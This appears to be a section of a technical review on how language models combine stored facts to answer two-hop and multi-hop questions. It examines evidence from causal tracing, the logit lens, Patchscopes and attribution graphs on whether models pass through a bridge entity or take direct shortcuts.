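The peak survives partly because models tend to give recalled answers a higher probability, so those answers have more probability to lose and recover. Suppose that noise lowers the probability of a recalled answer by 0.50. Restoring a middle-layer state at the subject recovers 0.25, and restoring a late state at the last token recovers 0.05. For a guessed answer, noise lowers the probability by only 0.04, and restoring the same states recovers 0.004 at the subject and 0.020 at the last token. Averaged over the two answers, the subject state recovers 0.127 and the last-token state 0.035, so the subject looks more than three times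 as important.

To give each prompt equal weight, Saynova and colleagues divided the recovered probability by the amount lost:

normalised effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / |P_clean − P_noised|.

In the invented example, the two states now tie at 30%. In the real mixture, the peak at the subject became weaker but did not disappear. Unequal probabilities therefore explain only part of the effect. The rest comes from averaging the three groups, because one has a strong peak at the subject and the other two have no strong peak elsewhere to cancel it.

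It's hard to say how far this affects the original finding. Saynova and colleagues inspected 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, all taken from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for their work. For 510 of them, the model might have used a superficial clue. About 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact, and some statements had both problems. Only about 478 (40%) looked like exact recall. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that mixing these cases produced the original peak, and their exact recall results support that peak. The finding seems to hold for recalled facts, but it doesn't describe correct answers in general.

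The groups differ in more than how the model reached its answer. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on low-probability predictions, the last token mattered more. Some of the contrast between recall and guesswork may therefore reflect the model's confidence.

A small classifier identified the kind of prediction from the tracing results alone 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. This suggests that the patterns appear in individual cases as well as in averages. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-2 XL's 1,322 exact recall prompts cover only 191 facts, and rewordings of the same fact could have appeared in both the training and test data.

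A more important limitation for two-hop questions is that PRISM has no group for subject–answer shortcuts. If a model has stored a link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, using that link is probably much like recalling any other fact about the song. We would then expect causal tracing to show a peak in the middle layers at the title, even though the model never used the intermediate answer, John Lennon. A researcher could easily mistake that peak for the first hop.

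### Two-hop answers with and without a readable bridge entity

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) sorted correct two-hop answers by whether the bridge entity was readable. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as film titles paired with their directors' birth years, and then a new title. For *Cape Fear*, the bridge entity is the director, Martin Scorsese, and the answer is his birth year, 1942.

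They applied the logit lens at every layer and at every token position from the title onwards. In each hidden state, they found the rank of the first token of the bridge entity's name ("Martin") among all tokens in the vocabulary. The score for one example is

bridge score = highest value of 1/rank over all layers and positions.

The score is 1 if "Martin" is the top candidate in any state, 0.5 if its best rank is second, and 0.05 if its best rank is twentieth. When a task allows the two steps in either order, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish, the score also counts the intermediate result of the other order.

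The analysis covered only examples where the model answered both single steps and the full task correctly. In Llama 3 3B, 12 of the 18 tasks had at least ten such examples, and six of those 12 were about facts. The task closest to the Imagine example, going from a song to its artist's birth year, had too few correct answers to be included.

In 82% of the examples, the score was either below 0.1, meaning the bridge entity never ranked in the top ten, or at least 0.5, meaning it ranked first or second somewhere. The figure was between 77% and 85% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this as a sign that models use two distinct mechanisms, one compositional and one direct.

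The 82% is weaker evidence for a division into two groups than it appears, because the middle of the scale covers only ranks three to ten. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if the bridge entity's best rank were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no such division, about 88% of examples would still fall at the extremes.

The differences between tasks are more convincing. With the logit lens, the opposite was readable in nearly every example when the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, but the director was readable in almost none when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. Averaged over all tasks, however, correct answers show a clear rise in the bridge entity's score between the subject and the answer. A study that reported only this average would give a layer for the first hop even in the film task, where the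 logit lens rarely found the director.

A readable bridge entity is also weak evidence that the model will answer correctly. Across tasks, the average bridge score accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. In the pooled results, the bridge entity was more readable in correct answers than in wrong ones, but Khandelwal and Pavlick think this mostly reflects the mix of tasks. Within individual tasks, it was often clearly readable even when the model answered incorrectly.

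### Testing whether the model uses the bridge entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the intermediate result affects the output. Their method needs two tasks with the same first step, such as translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish or into German. They ran the German task on one word and saved the hidden state where that word's opposite was most readable. They then inserted this state while the model ran the Spanish task on a different word. If the state carries the first word's opposite and the model uses it, the output should move towards the Spanish word for that opposite.

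The output shifted modestly toward the expected answer. In the translation tasks, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 on average, while the expected Spanish word's score rose by 0.20. The German word's score rose by 0.24, so the saved state also seems to have carried the finished German answer or a representation of the German task.

Patching effects differed clearly between examples with a readable intermediate result and those without one. In the tasks that go from a product to its company's headquarters or chief executive, patching had larger effects when the company was readable, although these effects were smaller than in the translation tasks. This supports the idea that a low bridge score often reflects a different computation, and not just a failure of the logit lens.

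The film task could not be part of this test because no other task in the set starts with the step from a film to its director. It is the clearest example of a direct route, but the only evidence for that route is that the logit lens did not detect the director.

### What predicts the route

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for a property of a task that predicts whether the bridge entity will be readable. A model has a vector E for each token it takes in and a vector U for each token it can produce. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector t to the subject's input vector gets close to the answer's output vector:

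U(answer) ≈ E(subject) + t.

If this works well for films and years, a model might get from the film to the year without retrieving the director. They fitted t on 100 examples of each task, averaging E over the tokens of the subject's name and using the first token of the answer for U. They then measured how close the predicted vectors were to the real ones on the remaining examples.

The bridge entity was less readable in tasks that better fitted a fixed shift. In Llama 3 3B, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in average bridge scores between tasks (r² = 0.65). In the four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. When Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes, r² fell to 0.30, so the strength of the relationship depends a good deal on the method used to read the hidden states.

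It's also unclear whether the fit measures a direct link. The fit of the second hop alone, from director to birth year in the film task, predicted the bridge scores nearly as well (r² = 0.51), while the fit of the first hop barely predicted them (r² = 0.02). The second hop and the full task have the same answers, so the correlation might partly reflect the type of answer. If the answers have similar output vectors, as years may, a fixed shift can land near all of them without containing any information about the particular film.

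"Direct" in this study means that the logit lens did not detect a bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not count how often subjects and answers appear together in training text, so they did not test whether co-occurrence produced the direct answers. They suggest that models may compute directly what their training has led them to represent well.

They also usually prompted the model with only pairs of subjects and answers, leaving out the relations to avoid pushing it towards composing. Most layer studies use prompts that name both relations, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that does not retrieve the director in the film task might do so when asked for "the birth year of the director of Cape Fear".

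### Sorting answers by neuron activity

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) instead sorted correct answers by neuron activity. It first used single-fact questions to find the MLP neurons that contribute most to each fact, then measured how active those neurons were when the model answered the two-hop question. It counted an answer as a shortcut if the neurons for either fact were much less active than on the single-fact question.

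By this measure, shortcuts made up 44% of correct answers in Mistral 7B, 39% in Llama 2 7B and 28% in Llama 3 8B when the models gave no written reasoning. In most of these cases, the neurons for the second fact were active but those for the first were not. When the models wrote out their reasoning after seeing worked examples, the shares fell to between 2% and 11%.

Another experiment in the same study casts some doubt on these labels. Setting the neurons for both facts to zero made 92% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers wrong, compared with 4% for the same number of random neurons. But the study had labelled only 72% of the correct answers as using both facts. So at least 20% of all correct answers must have depended on these neurons despite being labelled as shortcuts, or about 70% of the shortcut group. The same calculation gives about 49% for Mistral 7B.

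One possible reason is that some of the neurons for the second fact promote the answer whichever route the model takes. The same problem affected Ju and colleagues' neuron measure, and it could also explain why the second fact so often looked active in shortcut answers.

The study doesn't show whether direct and composed answers differ in which layers are active, because it averages activity over neurons from all layers. Researchers could use the same categories to compare them layer by layer, but the labels would need to be more reliable first.

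### Countries and years in SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to read Mistral 7B's hidden states on questions from SOCRATES, the dataset they had filtered for shortcuts. They read the states at two positions, the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity ("the year Scarlett Johansson was born") and the end of the prompt. They scored the results as Biran and colleagues did, but replaced the Syria example in the standard prompt with one about the video game StarCraft so that the prompt would not contain a country.

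As noted in the earlier comparison of routes, the researchers could read the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. They chose questions for which the model knew both single facts, whether or not it answered the two-hop prompt correctly. Models rarely compose through years, so the model probably failed most of the year questions. The result may therefore reflect when the first hop succeeds more than which route leads to a correct answer.

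The scoring may also favour countries over birth years. Universities are the subjects of 138 of the 166 country questions in SOCRATES. If a hidden state represents only the university, the model might still describe it as "a university in South Korea", which would count as finding the bridge entity. A description of a person is less likely to include a birth year.

The country and year questions both came from the filtered dataset, so the experiment can't support Pan and colleagues' statement that shortcut-prone questions "bypass this internal construction entirely". Yang and colleagues used their shortcut-prone set only to compare accuracy and did not read hidden states on it, so the bridge entity might be just as readable in that set.

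### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to divide two-hop questions by whether their subjects and answers co-occur and then repeat the layer measurements on each group. Recent work still pools the two groups. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* drew its questions at random from a version of MQuAKE, where subjects and answers often appear together, and combined the importance scores for all the questions.

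The experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could test Biran and colleagues' questions on a model with public training data, such as OLMo 7B, keeping only those where the model gets both single facts and the two-hop answer right. For each question, the researcher would count the training passages that mention the subject and the answer but not the bridge entity, since Karmim and colleagues' results suggest these passages are the most likely to create a direct link. The researcher would then divide the questions into a group with many such passages and a group with none.

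The groups would need to have the same mix of relations and similarly famous subjects. Matching them on the probability of the final answer would also help, because the PRISM results show that this affects causal tracing. For each question, the researcher would then record the layer where each entity first becomes readable, and replace the bridge entity as Yao and colleagues did. The replacement is needed because co-occurrence only makes a direct link more likely, and Lin and colleagues showed that a model can learn one without it.

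| Does replacing the bridge entity fail more often in the co-occurring group? | Do the layers differ between the groups? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Direct links have shifted the layer averages in pooled studies |
| Yes | No | Direct links are present, but their answers become readable at about the same depth |
| No | Yes | Something else, such as fame, affects the layers |
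| No | No | Direct links are rare in both groups, or co-occurrence doesn't predict them |

The average layer at which answers become readable could differ little between the groups even if direct answers become readable much earlier than composed ones. Suppose direct answers become readable eight layers earlier. If they make up 60% of the co-occurring group and 20% of the other, the group averages differ by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 layers. If the shares are 30% and 20%, the averages differ by only 0.8 layers.

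Suppose also that the layer varies between questions with a standard deviation of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d layers at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

392/d²

questions in each group. That is about 40 questions for a difference of 3.2 layers but more than 600 for a difference of 0.8. The largest correct group in Biran and colleagues' layer analysis had 656 questions in total, so a study of that size could miss a modest effect. A larger sample should be possible for some models, since LLaMA 2 7B answered about 6,400 of the filtered questions correctly.

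SOCRATES and its shortcut-prone counterpart would be a less promising starting point, because a 7B model would probably answer too few of the filtered questions correctly to make a large enough group.

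## Why can the answer be readable before the bridge entity?

If a model finds the bridge entity first and the answer second, researchers should be able to read them in that order. Longer questions are a harder test of this prediction, because the model must fit more steps into the same number of layers. One four-hop question in MQuAKE asks for the capital of the country where the sport associated with Nick Rimando's position originated. The chain runs from Rimando to goalkeeper, association football, England and London, so it has three bridge entities. If the model follows this chain in order, "goalkeeper" should become readable well before "London".

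Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to compare questions of two, three and four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For four-hop questions in Llama, the answer on average became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject. They call this layer-order inversion and consider it incompatible with a strictly sequential account.

The table shows the average first layer at which each entity was readable, across questions that the model answered correctly and for which it knew each individual fact.

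| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge entity at end of subject | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In the two-hop averages, the answer is not readable before the bridge entity in either model, which agrees with the order that Biran and colleagues found. The answer comes first in only one of the six rows. GPT-J's four-hop answers appear about four layers after the first bridge entity, although 42 questions are too few to conclude much from.

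The trend is clearer in individual questions. Among the questions where Patchscopes could read both entities in Llama, the share in which the answer was readable first rose from 37.2% with two hops to 46.0% with three and 69.8% with four. The four-hop figure is based on 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%. There are several possible reasons for this increase.

### Recalling many candidates at once

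Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall. In their version, MLPs in shallow layers recall many candidate entities at once, including some from later hops. Attention in deeper layers then strengthens the candidates that fit the question. For the Rimando question, the shallow layers might recall "goalkeeper", "England" and "London" together, and the deeper layers would select "London".

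The recall of the answer has two sources, which can reinforce each other. One is the hidden state at the current position, where Rimando's name might trigger recall of his sport and then of things related to it. The other is the context from earlier tokens. Words like "capital", "country" and "sport" make "London" more likely at the last token, even if the model hasn't yet identified the sport. A partly recalled bridge entity can raise the probability of the answer without ever becoming readable itself.

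Some of the evidence comes from comparing hidden states. At the subject, the state for a multi-hop question starts out similar to the state for its first single-hop question. Through the layers, it becomes less similar to that state and more similar to the states for the later single-hop questions. That fits broad recall, but a model that worked through the hops in order could show the same change. The readings at the last token are harder to reconcile with working in order. In Llama's four-hop questions, the answer and bridge entities first became readable there in the reverse order of the chain, at these average layers: 4.2 for the answer, 6.1 for the third bridge entity, 13.2 for the second and 19.4 for the first.

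Liu and colleagues explain back-patching as a way to strengthen weak recall, much as Yao and colleagues did for some questions. They explain written reasoning similarly, saying that each intermediate entity the model writes down becomes context for recalling the next. They argue that the sequential account does not easily explain why writing helps. That argument seems wrong, because writing down a bridge entity lets the next lookup use all the layers.

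### Do the early signals matter?

A readable answer in layer 4 might have no effect on the output, so Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting corrupted hidden states into otherwise normal runs. Causal tracing corrupts the subject at the input, but they avoided this because it could disrupt every route to the answer and make the contribution of later states hard to isolate. They found that early signals at the last token mattered more in GPT-J, the weaker of the two models.

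This suggests that the model uses something in those early states, but corrupting a state removes all its information, including what the question asks for. The result also does not fit well with the layer averages, since the inversion appears in Llama but not in GPT-J. One would expect the same result if the early answers came from shortcuts, because a weaker model may compose less often and rely more on guesses from the wording.

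### Shortcuts in longer chains

Liu and colleagues applied neither a co-occurrence filter nor a prompt-ablation filter. Ju and colleagues found that MQuAKE's subjects and answers often appear together, so some of the early answers may come from subject–answer shortcuts. Others may come from relation–answer shortcuts.

The recall account does not exclude either shortcut. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the answer as a sum over possible paths, and one of these is a direct recall path that skips the bridge entities. A simplified version is

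P(answer) ≈ c·hⁿ + d·s,

where n is the number of hops, h is the chance that each hop succeeds, and s is the chance that direct recall succeeds. The weights c and d give how much the model relies on each path.

This formula gives a reason to expect more inversion in longer chains even if direct recall is no more common there. Suppose c = 0.8, h = 0.6, d = 0.2 and s = 0.5. With two hops, the sequential path contributes 0.288 and direct recall 0.100, so direct recall accounts for 26% of correct answers. With four hops, the sequential path contributes 0.104, and direct recall's share rises to 49%. In a study restricted to correct answers, inversion would then become more common as chains grow, even though the model handles short and long chains the same way.

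Llama's accuracy suggests that something like this may be happening. When Llama knew every fact involved, it answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. A two-hop question requires one join between facts, and a four-hop question requires three. If each join worked 59% of the time, independently of the others, four-hop accuracy would be about 21% (0.59³) rather than 41%. GPT-J also did better than expected, answering 19% of four-hop questions correctly against a prediction of 8% or 9%.

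Direct answers could explain this, but accuracy would also fall more slowly than this calculation predicts if a model joined facts reliably for some subjects and rarely for others. Still, it is odd that Llama did as well with four hops as with three.

### Where the chains end

Four-hop questions may simply have answers that are easier to guess. The rules for building *MQuAKE* allow a country to appear only as the result of one of the last two hops. A four-hop chain can therefore reach a country at its third hop and end with a fact about it, or end on the country itself. The dataset's sample four-hop questions end in a continent, a language and a capital. There are only a few continents, and a model that guesses "English" for a language will often be right.

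GPT-J's results with written reasoning also suggest that some answers are easy to guess. Before any facts were edited, the model correctly answered 39.5% of two-hop questions, 31.1% of three-hop questions and 52.4% of four-hop questions. Each extra hop adds another chance of error, so the four-hop score should be the lowest. Easily guessed answers would explain why it is the highest, though the samples also differ in other ways.

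The layers where the answer becomes readable give some reason to suspect guesses more than links between particular subjects and answers. In Llama's four-hop questions, the answer was readable slightly earlier at the last token than at the subject (layer 4.2 versus 4.6). The difference grew to 4.5 layers after Liu and colleagues filtered out the outputs least related to the questions. If the answer came from the subject's hidden state, it should usually appear there first. A subject–answer shortcut is still possible, though, because the last token can attend to the subject's name in the lowest layers.

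Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that the questions often leave out part of the chain. For example, one two-hop question should ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions ask only for Mohler's religion. A model can answer the question as written in one step, so it need not represent the employer at all. All three versions omit part of the chain for 672 of the 3,000 questions in the commonly used subset. A language model (GPT-3.5) wrote the questions from the chains, and longer chains give it more to leave out, so the problem could be worse with four hops.

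### Noise in the shallow layers

The early answers might also be an artefact of Patchscopes. When a hidden state from a shallow layer contains little that the model can describe, the model may generate unrelated text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs often name common entities such as countries and cities, which can match the right entity by coincidence. The standard Patchscopes prompt, which they used, makes this more likely because its examples mention Syria and South Korea.

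Looking for the first layer where an entity appears makes the noise worse. Suppose the output from each shallow layer has an independent 10% chance of naming a particular country by accident. That country will appear in at least one of the first five layers in 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵). For a rarer entity with a 1% chance, the figure is 5%.

Noise alone could produce more inversion in longer chains. In a two-hop MQuAKE question, both the bridge entity and the answer can be countries, so accidental matches can make either appear early. In a four-hop question, the first two bridge entities cannot be countries, but the third bridge entity and the answer can. The averages at Llama's last token split the same way, with the first two bridge entities at layers 19.4 and 13.2 and the third bridge entity and the answer at 6.1 and 4.2. The three-hop results fit less well, because the second bridge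 entity can be a country but first became readable only at layer 15.3.

The questions that Biran and colleagues wrote don't have this imbalance. In the version that Kim and colleagues adapted, a country is the bridge entity 18,893 times and the answer 13,213 times. Country names that appear by chance would make the bridge entity seem readable early at least as often as the answer, so a two-hop study could miss an effect that appears in longer MQuAKE chains.

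Liu and colleagues tried to remove the noise by measuring how similar each Patchscopes output was to the original question and discarding the least similar 90%, either across the whole dataset or for each question. Without filtering, Llama's four-hop answers appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity. The gap fell to 0.2 layers with the dataset-wide filter and 0.8 with the per-question filter. The answers still appeared first in both cases, but a gap of 0.2 layers is very small. They also tried dropping outputs from the shallowest layers, but this removes the early readings, so it can't show whether they are genuine.

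Similarity to the question is also a doubtful test for this kind of noise. A stray sentence about a country will resemble a question that asks about a country's capital, so the filters may keep some of the outputs that it is most important to remove. A better control would check how often the same hidden states yield the answers to other questions of the same type. If the early states for the Rimando question produce "Paris" and "Rome" as often as "London", then the appearance of "London" is not evidence that those states encode the answer.

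Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found the right answer less readable on questions that the models got wrong, despite having learned every fact, than on questions the models got right. This held at both the subject and the last token. Random outputs should match the right answer equally often in both groups if the answers are equally common, but they may not be, because models probably do better on questions with common answers. Even so, the difference suggests that at least some of the readings reflect how the model processes the question.

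### Splitting the questions

To separate these explanations, it would help to know whether the subject and answer often appear together in text, preferably in passages that don't name the bridge entity, and whether the model can guess the answer without the subject. Kim and colleagues' question set includes prompts that omit the subject, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?", which could be used to test whether the model can guess the answer this way.

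Ju and colleagues' examples suggest what each group would contain. The sorting by guessability here is only a judgement, and a researcher would need to check it on the model.

| | Answer probably easy to guess | Answer probably hard to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer often appear together | Rhode Island → English | Fanta → Atlanta |
| Subject and answer never appear together in the Wikipedia search | Nick Rimando → London | Alvar Aalto → Mikael Agricola |

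The Rimando question shows why a co-occurrence filter alone would not be enough. Rimando's name never appears with London in either collection that Ju and colleagues searched, so the question would pass the filter. But many sports began in England, so a model could easily guess London without knowing who Rimando is.

| Explanation | Where early answers should be common | Further check |
|---|---|---|
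| Broad recall in shallow layers | All four groups, including questions like the one about Aalto | Longer chains should show more inversion even when the answers are of the same type |
| Subject–answer shortcut | Questions whose subject and answer often appear together, whether or not the answer is easy to guess | The early answer should disappear when another subject replaces the original |
| Relation–answer shortcut | Questions with easily guessed answers, whether or not the names appear together | The early answer should remain when the subject is missing |
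| Decoding noise | Questions with very common names as answers, which will mostly be easy to guess | The same name should be as readable in hidden states from unrelated prompts |

The group with neither property is the most informative. If the answer still came first in most of those questions once noise was properly controlled for, shortcuts learned from shared passages and guesses from the wording would be poor explanations. Broad recall would then look much more plausible, though not certain, because Lin and colleagues showed that a direct route can form without co-occurrence. If the answer no longer came first in that group, the four-hop result would be evidence more about MQuAKE than about how models combine facts.

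Llama's results cover too few questions to settle this. Dividing its 116 usable four-hop questions evenly into four groups would leave 29 in each, and an inversion rate of 70% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The real groups would be uneven, and the one with neither property would probably be among the smallest.

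## Can both routes run in one forward pass, and how is each one's share measured?

A model may take both a direct and a composed route to the same answer in one forward pass. For example, a direct link from "Imagine" and a composed route through John Lennon could each raise the score for "Yoko Ono". Sorting questions into direct and composed ones leaves out this case because it assumes that the model takes a single route to each answer.

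Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this kind of overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes their prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Dallas is the subject, Texas the bridge entity and Austin the answer.

### Tracing Dallas to Austin

Their evidence begins with an attribution graph, a map of the internal steps that raised or lowered the score of the model's output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a substitute for the model's MLP sublayers. It is made of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

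The researchers then run the prompt through the substitute, keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With those parts fixed, features affect one another in a simple way:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

A feature's total input is the sum of these influences. Finally, the researchers drop the parts of the graph that matter little to the output and manually group features with related meanings.

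In the composed route of the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that promote capital names, and together these raise the score for "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. They found parallel pathways on almost every prompt they investigated.

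Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, that responds mostly to "Dallas" but also, more weakly, to Texas and its counties. A direct connection from such a feature to Austin would bypass the Texas group in the graph but could still carry some information about the state.

### Replacing Texas with California

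An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but left the "Texas" features largely intact.

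These results match the graph, but suppressing Dallas can't separate the routes, because both start there. Replacing the bridge entity is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues identified the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas, so a direct link from Dallas would not explain that answer. Replacements needed a stronger intervention when the new entity was not a US state.

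Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. We therefore can't infer from the Dallas result how often the two routes coexist.

Plenty of text about Texas mentions both Dallas and Austin, so a co-occurrence filter would discard this question even though the model demonstrably uses the composed route. Keeping the question and measuring how much each route contributes would be more useful for a localisation study.

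### Dividing the answer between the routes

Causal mediation analysis can measure each route's share. As *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) explains, it separates an input's effect through an intermediate step from its effect through other paths. Here the input is the subject and the intermediate step is the bridge entity.

Let P(s, b) be the probability of "Austin" when the prompt names subject s and the researcher sets the model's representation of the bridge entity to b. An ordinary run on the Dallas prompt gives P(Dallas, Texas), and an ordinary run on the Oakland prompt gives P(Oakland, California). Two more runs mix them. In one, the prompt names Dallas but the researcher replaces Texas with California. In the other, the prompt names Oakland but the researcher holds the bridge entity at Texas. Then

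mediated effect = P(Dallas, Texas) − P(Dallas, California)

direct effect = P(Dallas, Texas) − P(Oakland, Texas)

total effect = P(Dallas, Texas) − P(Oakland, California).

Here are some invented probabilities.

| Subject in the prompt | Bridge entity in the model | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 0.80 |
| Dallas | California | 0.30 |
| Oakland | Texas | 0.60 |
| Oakland | California | 0.02 |

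The mediated effect is 0.50, the direct effect is 0.20 and the total is 0.78. The first two add up to only 0.70 because the effect of changing the bridge entity depends on the subject. Replacing Texas lowers the output for Austin by 0.50 when Dallas is in the prompt, while putting Texas in raises it by 0.58 when Oakland is in the prompt. The composed route's share of the total is 64% using the first figure and 74% using the second, which leaves 26% to 36% for the direct route.

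Both calculations are legitimate. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for them, which correspond to the necessity and sufficiency tests in activation patching. Reporting both shares would show how much the answer depends on the choice of calculation.

The example also shows why a successful swap does not measure each route's share. Suppose the model gives "Sacramento" a probability of 0.50 when California replaces Texas in the Dallas prompt. It answers "Sacramento", so the swap succeeds, but "Austin" still has a probability of 0.30, nearly all of it from the direct route. The Sacramento result in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the high swap success rates that Yao and colleagues found are both compatible with a substantial direct contribution.

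### What can distort the shares

When a researcher disables one part of a model, later parts may compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, where the model must work out which person a sentence should name next. One group of attention heads normally supplies the name, and a backup group takes over if those heads fail. The usual method gave an effect of 0.14 for the main group and 0.74 for the backups, which gets their importance backwards. When the researchers held samples of downstream components at their normal values to prevent this compensation, the main group's effect rose to 1.16, against 0.60 for the backups.

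Removing Texas might likewise strengthen the direct link from Dallas, which would make the mediated effect look too small. But the same remedy is awkward to apply here, because the second hop is also downstream of Texas. If a researcher holds the second hop's components fixed too, the new bridge entity can't change the answer. Ideally, the researcher would fix only the direct route's components, but that requires knowing which ones they are.

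Each route's share also depends on whether it is measured in scores or probabilities. Suppose that Austin starts 2 points behind its rivals and each route independently adds 3 points to its score. Austin's probability is then about 12% with neither route, 73% with one and 98% with both. Removing the composed route from the full model loses only 25 of the 86 percentage points that the two routes add together, a share of 29%, while adding it to a model with neither route gains 61 percentage points, a share of 71%. Measured in scores, the share is half either way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use differences between scores, which avoids this problem, though the routes may still interact. For example, a link from Dallas to Austin might help only when the model has already narrowed the options to Texan cities.

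Interventions can also be too large. If the Texas features normally add 2 points to Austin's score, setting them to zero removes 2 points. Setting them to minus twice their normal activation removes 6, assuming the effect is linear. The larger intervention is a reasonable way to check that a connection exists, but it overstates how much the model normally relies on it.

A more basic problem with large interventions is that they can make the model's output incoherent. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to redirect Gemma 2 2B's answers by suppressing features for one entity and amplifying those for another, by default at 20 times their normal strength. When they adjusted the strength, most of the successful swaps they found were near 2.4 or 6.9. At 20, the model sometimes produced nonsense. For example, when they tried to replace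 Ohio with Oklahoma, the output began with a fragment of programming code, but the same swap worked at 5. In three of their four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, without steering the model towards the intended one. A fall in the probability of an original answer such as "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has removed the right representation.

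The replacement state may also already contain an answer. A hidden state from late in the Oakland prompt may encode Sacramento as well as California, so inserting it could change the output without any second hop.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports a related control in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. On chains of ten facts, the researchers replaced the state for an intermediate entity with one from a chain that had reached the same entity through a different relation. The model still gave the original answer in 98.3% to 99.9% of cases, so the state seems to work much the same however the model reached the entity. But the rest of the chain was unchanged, so both chains had the same final answer, and the control can't rule out that the state contained that answer.

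A better donor for the Dallas question would be "The governor of the state containing Oakland is". Its hidden state should represent California, but any answer already computed in it would be a governor. If inserting it produced "Sacramento", the model would probably have looked up the capital after the swap. Khandelwal and Pavlick used donors of this kind in their translation tasks and found that the donor's own answer became more likely too.

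Finally, the swap may leave some of the old bridge entity behind. When Shalev and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B for the first letter of the colour of a banana, the middle layers activated several colours and the later layers activated the matching letters. A model might similarly hold several candidate states, or represent Texas in features that nobody has labelled. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a published hand-labelled graph accounts for only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output. Birardi and Paulo raised this to 53% by grouping 458 features automatically. Anything about Texas that survives the swap still supports "Austin", and the calculation can wrongly count that support as part of the direct route's share.

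### Tests on many prompts

Patel and colleagues looked for the bridge entity in 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. They built an attribution graph for each question in Gemma 2 2B and had GPT-5 mini group the features based on short descriptions. This produced a group for the bridge entity in 97 cases. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found suitable features in two of them.

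Their graphs kept only the roughly 40 to 80 most influential features, so finding the bridge entity there is better evidence that the model uses it than reading it from a hidden state would be. In direct tests, switching a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

This shows that the bridge entity is present and affects the answer, but not how much the composed route contributes. The pipeline could find Texas whether that route supplied 90% of Austin's score or 10%. Patel and colleagues didn't run the complementary test, changing the subject while holding the bridge entity fixed, so there is no direct effect to compare with the bridge entity's effect. GPT-5 mini was also given each prompt, which may have made it more likely to label a group with the expected state.

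Birardi and Paulo come closer to comparing the two routes by varying which features they swap between questions: those for the subject, the bridge entity, the answer or some combination. They counted a swap as successful if the first token of the intended answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation. The table shows the success rates at the default strength for questions about state capitals (2,450 swaps per row), who wrote the book in which a character appears (90) and who founded the company that makes a product (132).

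| Features replaced | Capitals | Authors | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Bridge entity | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Answer | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
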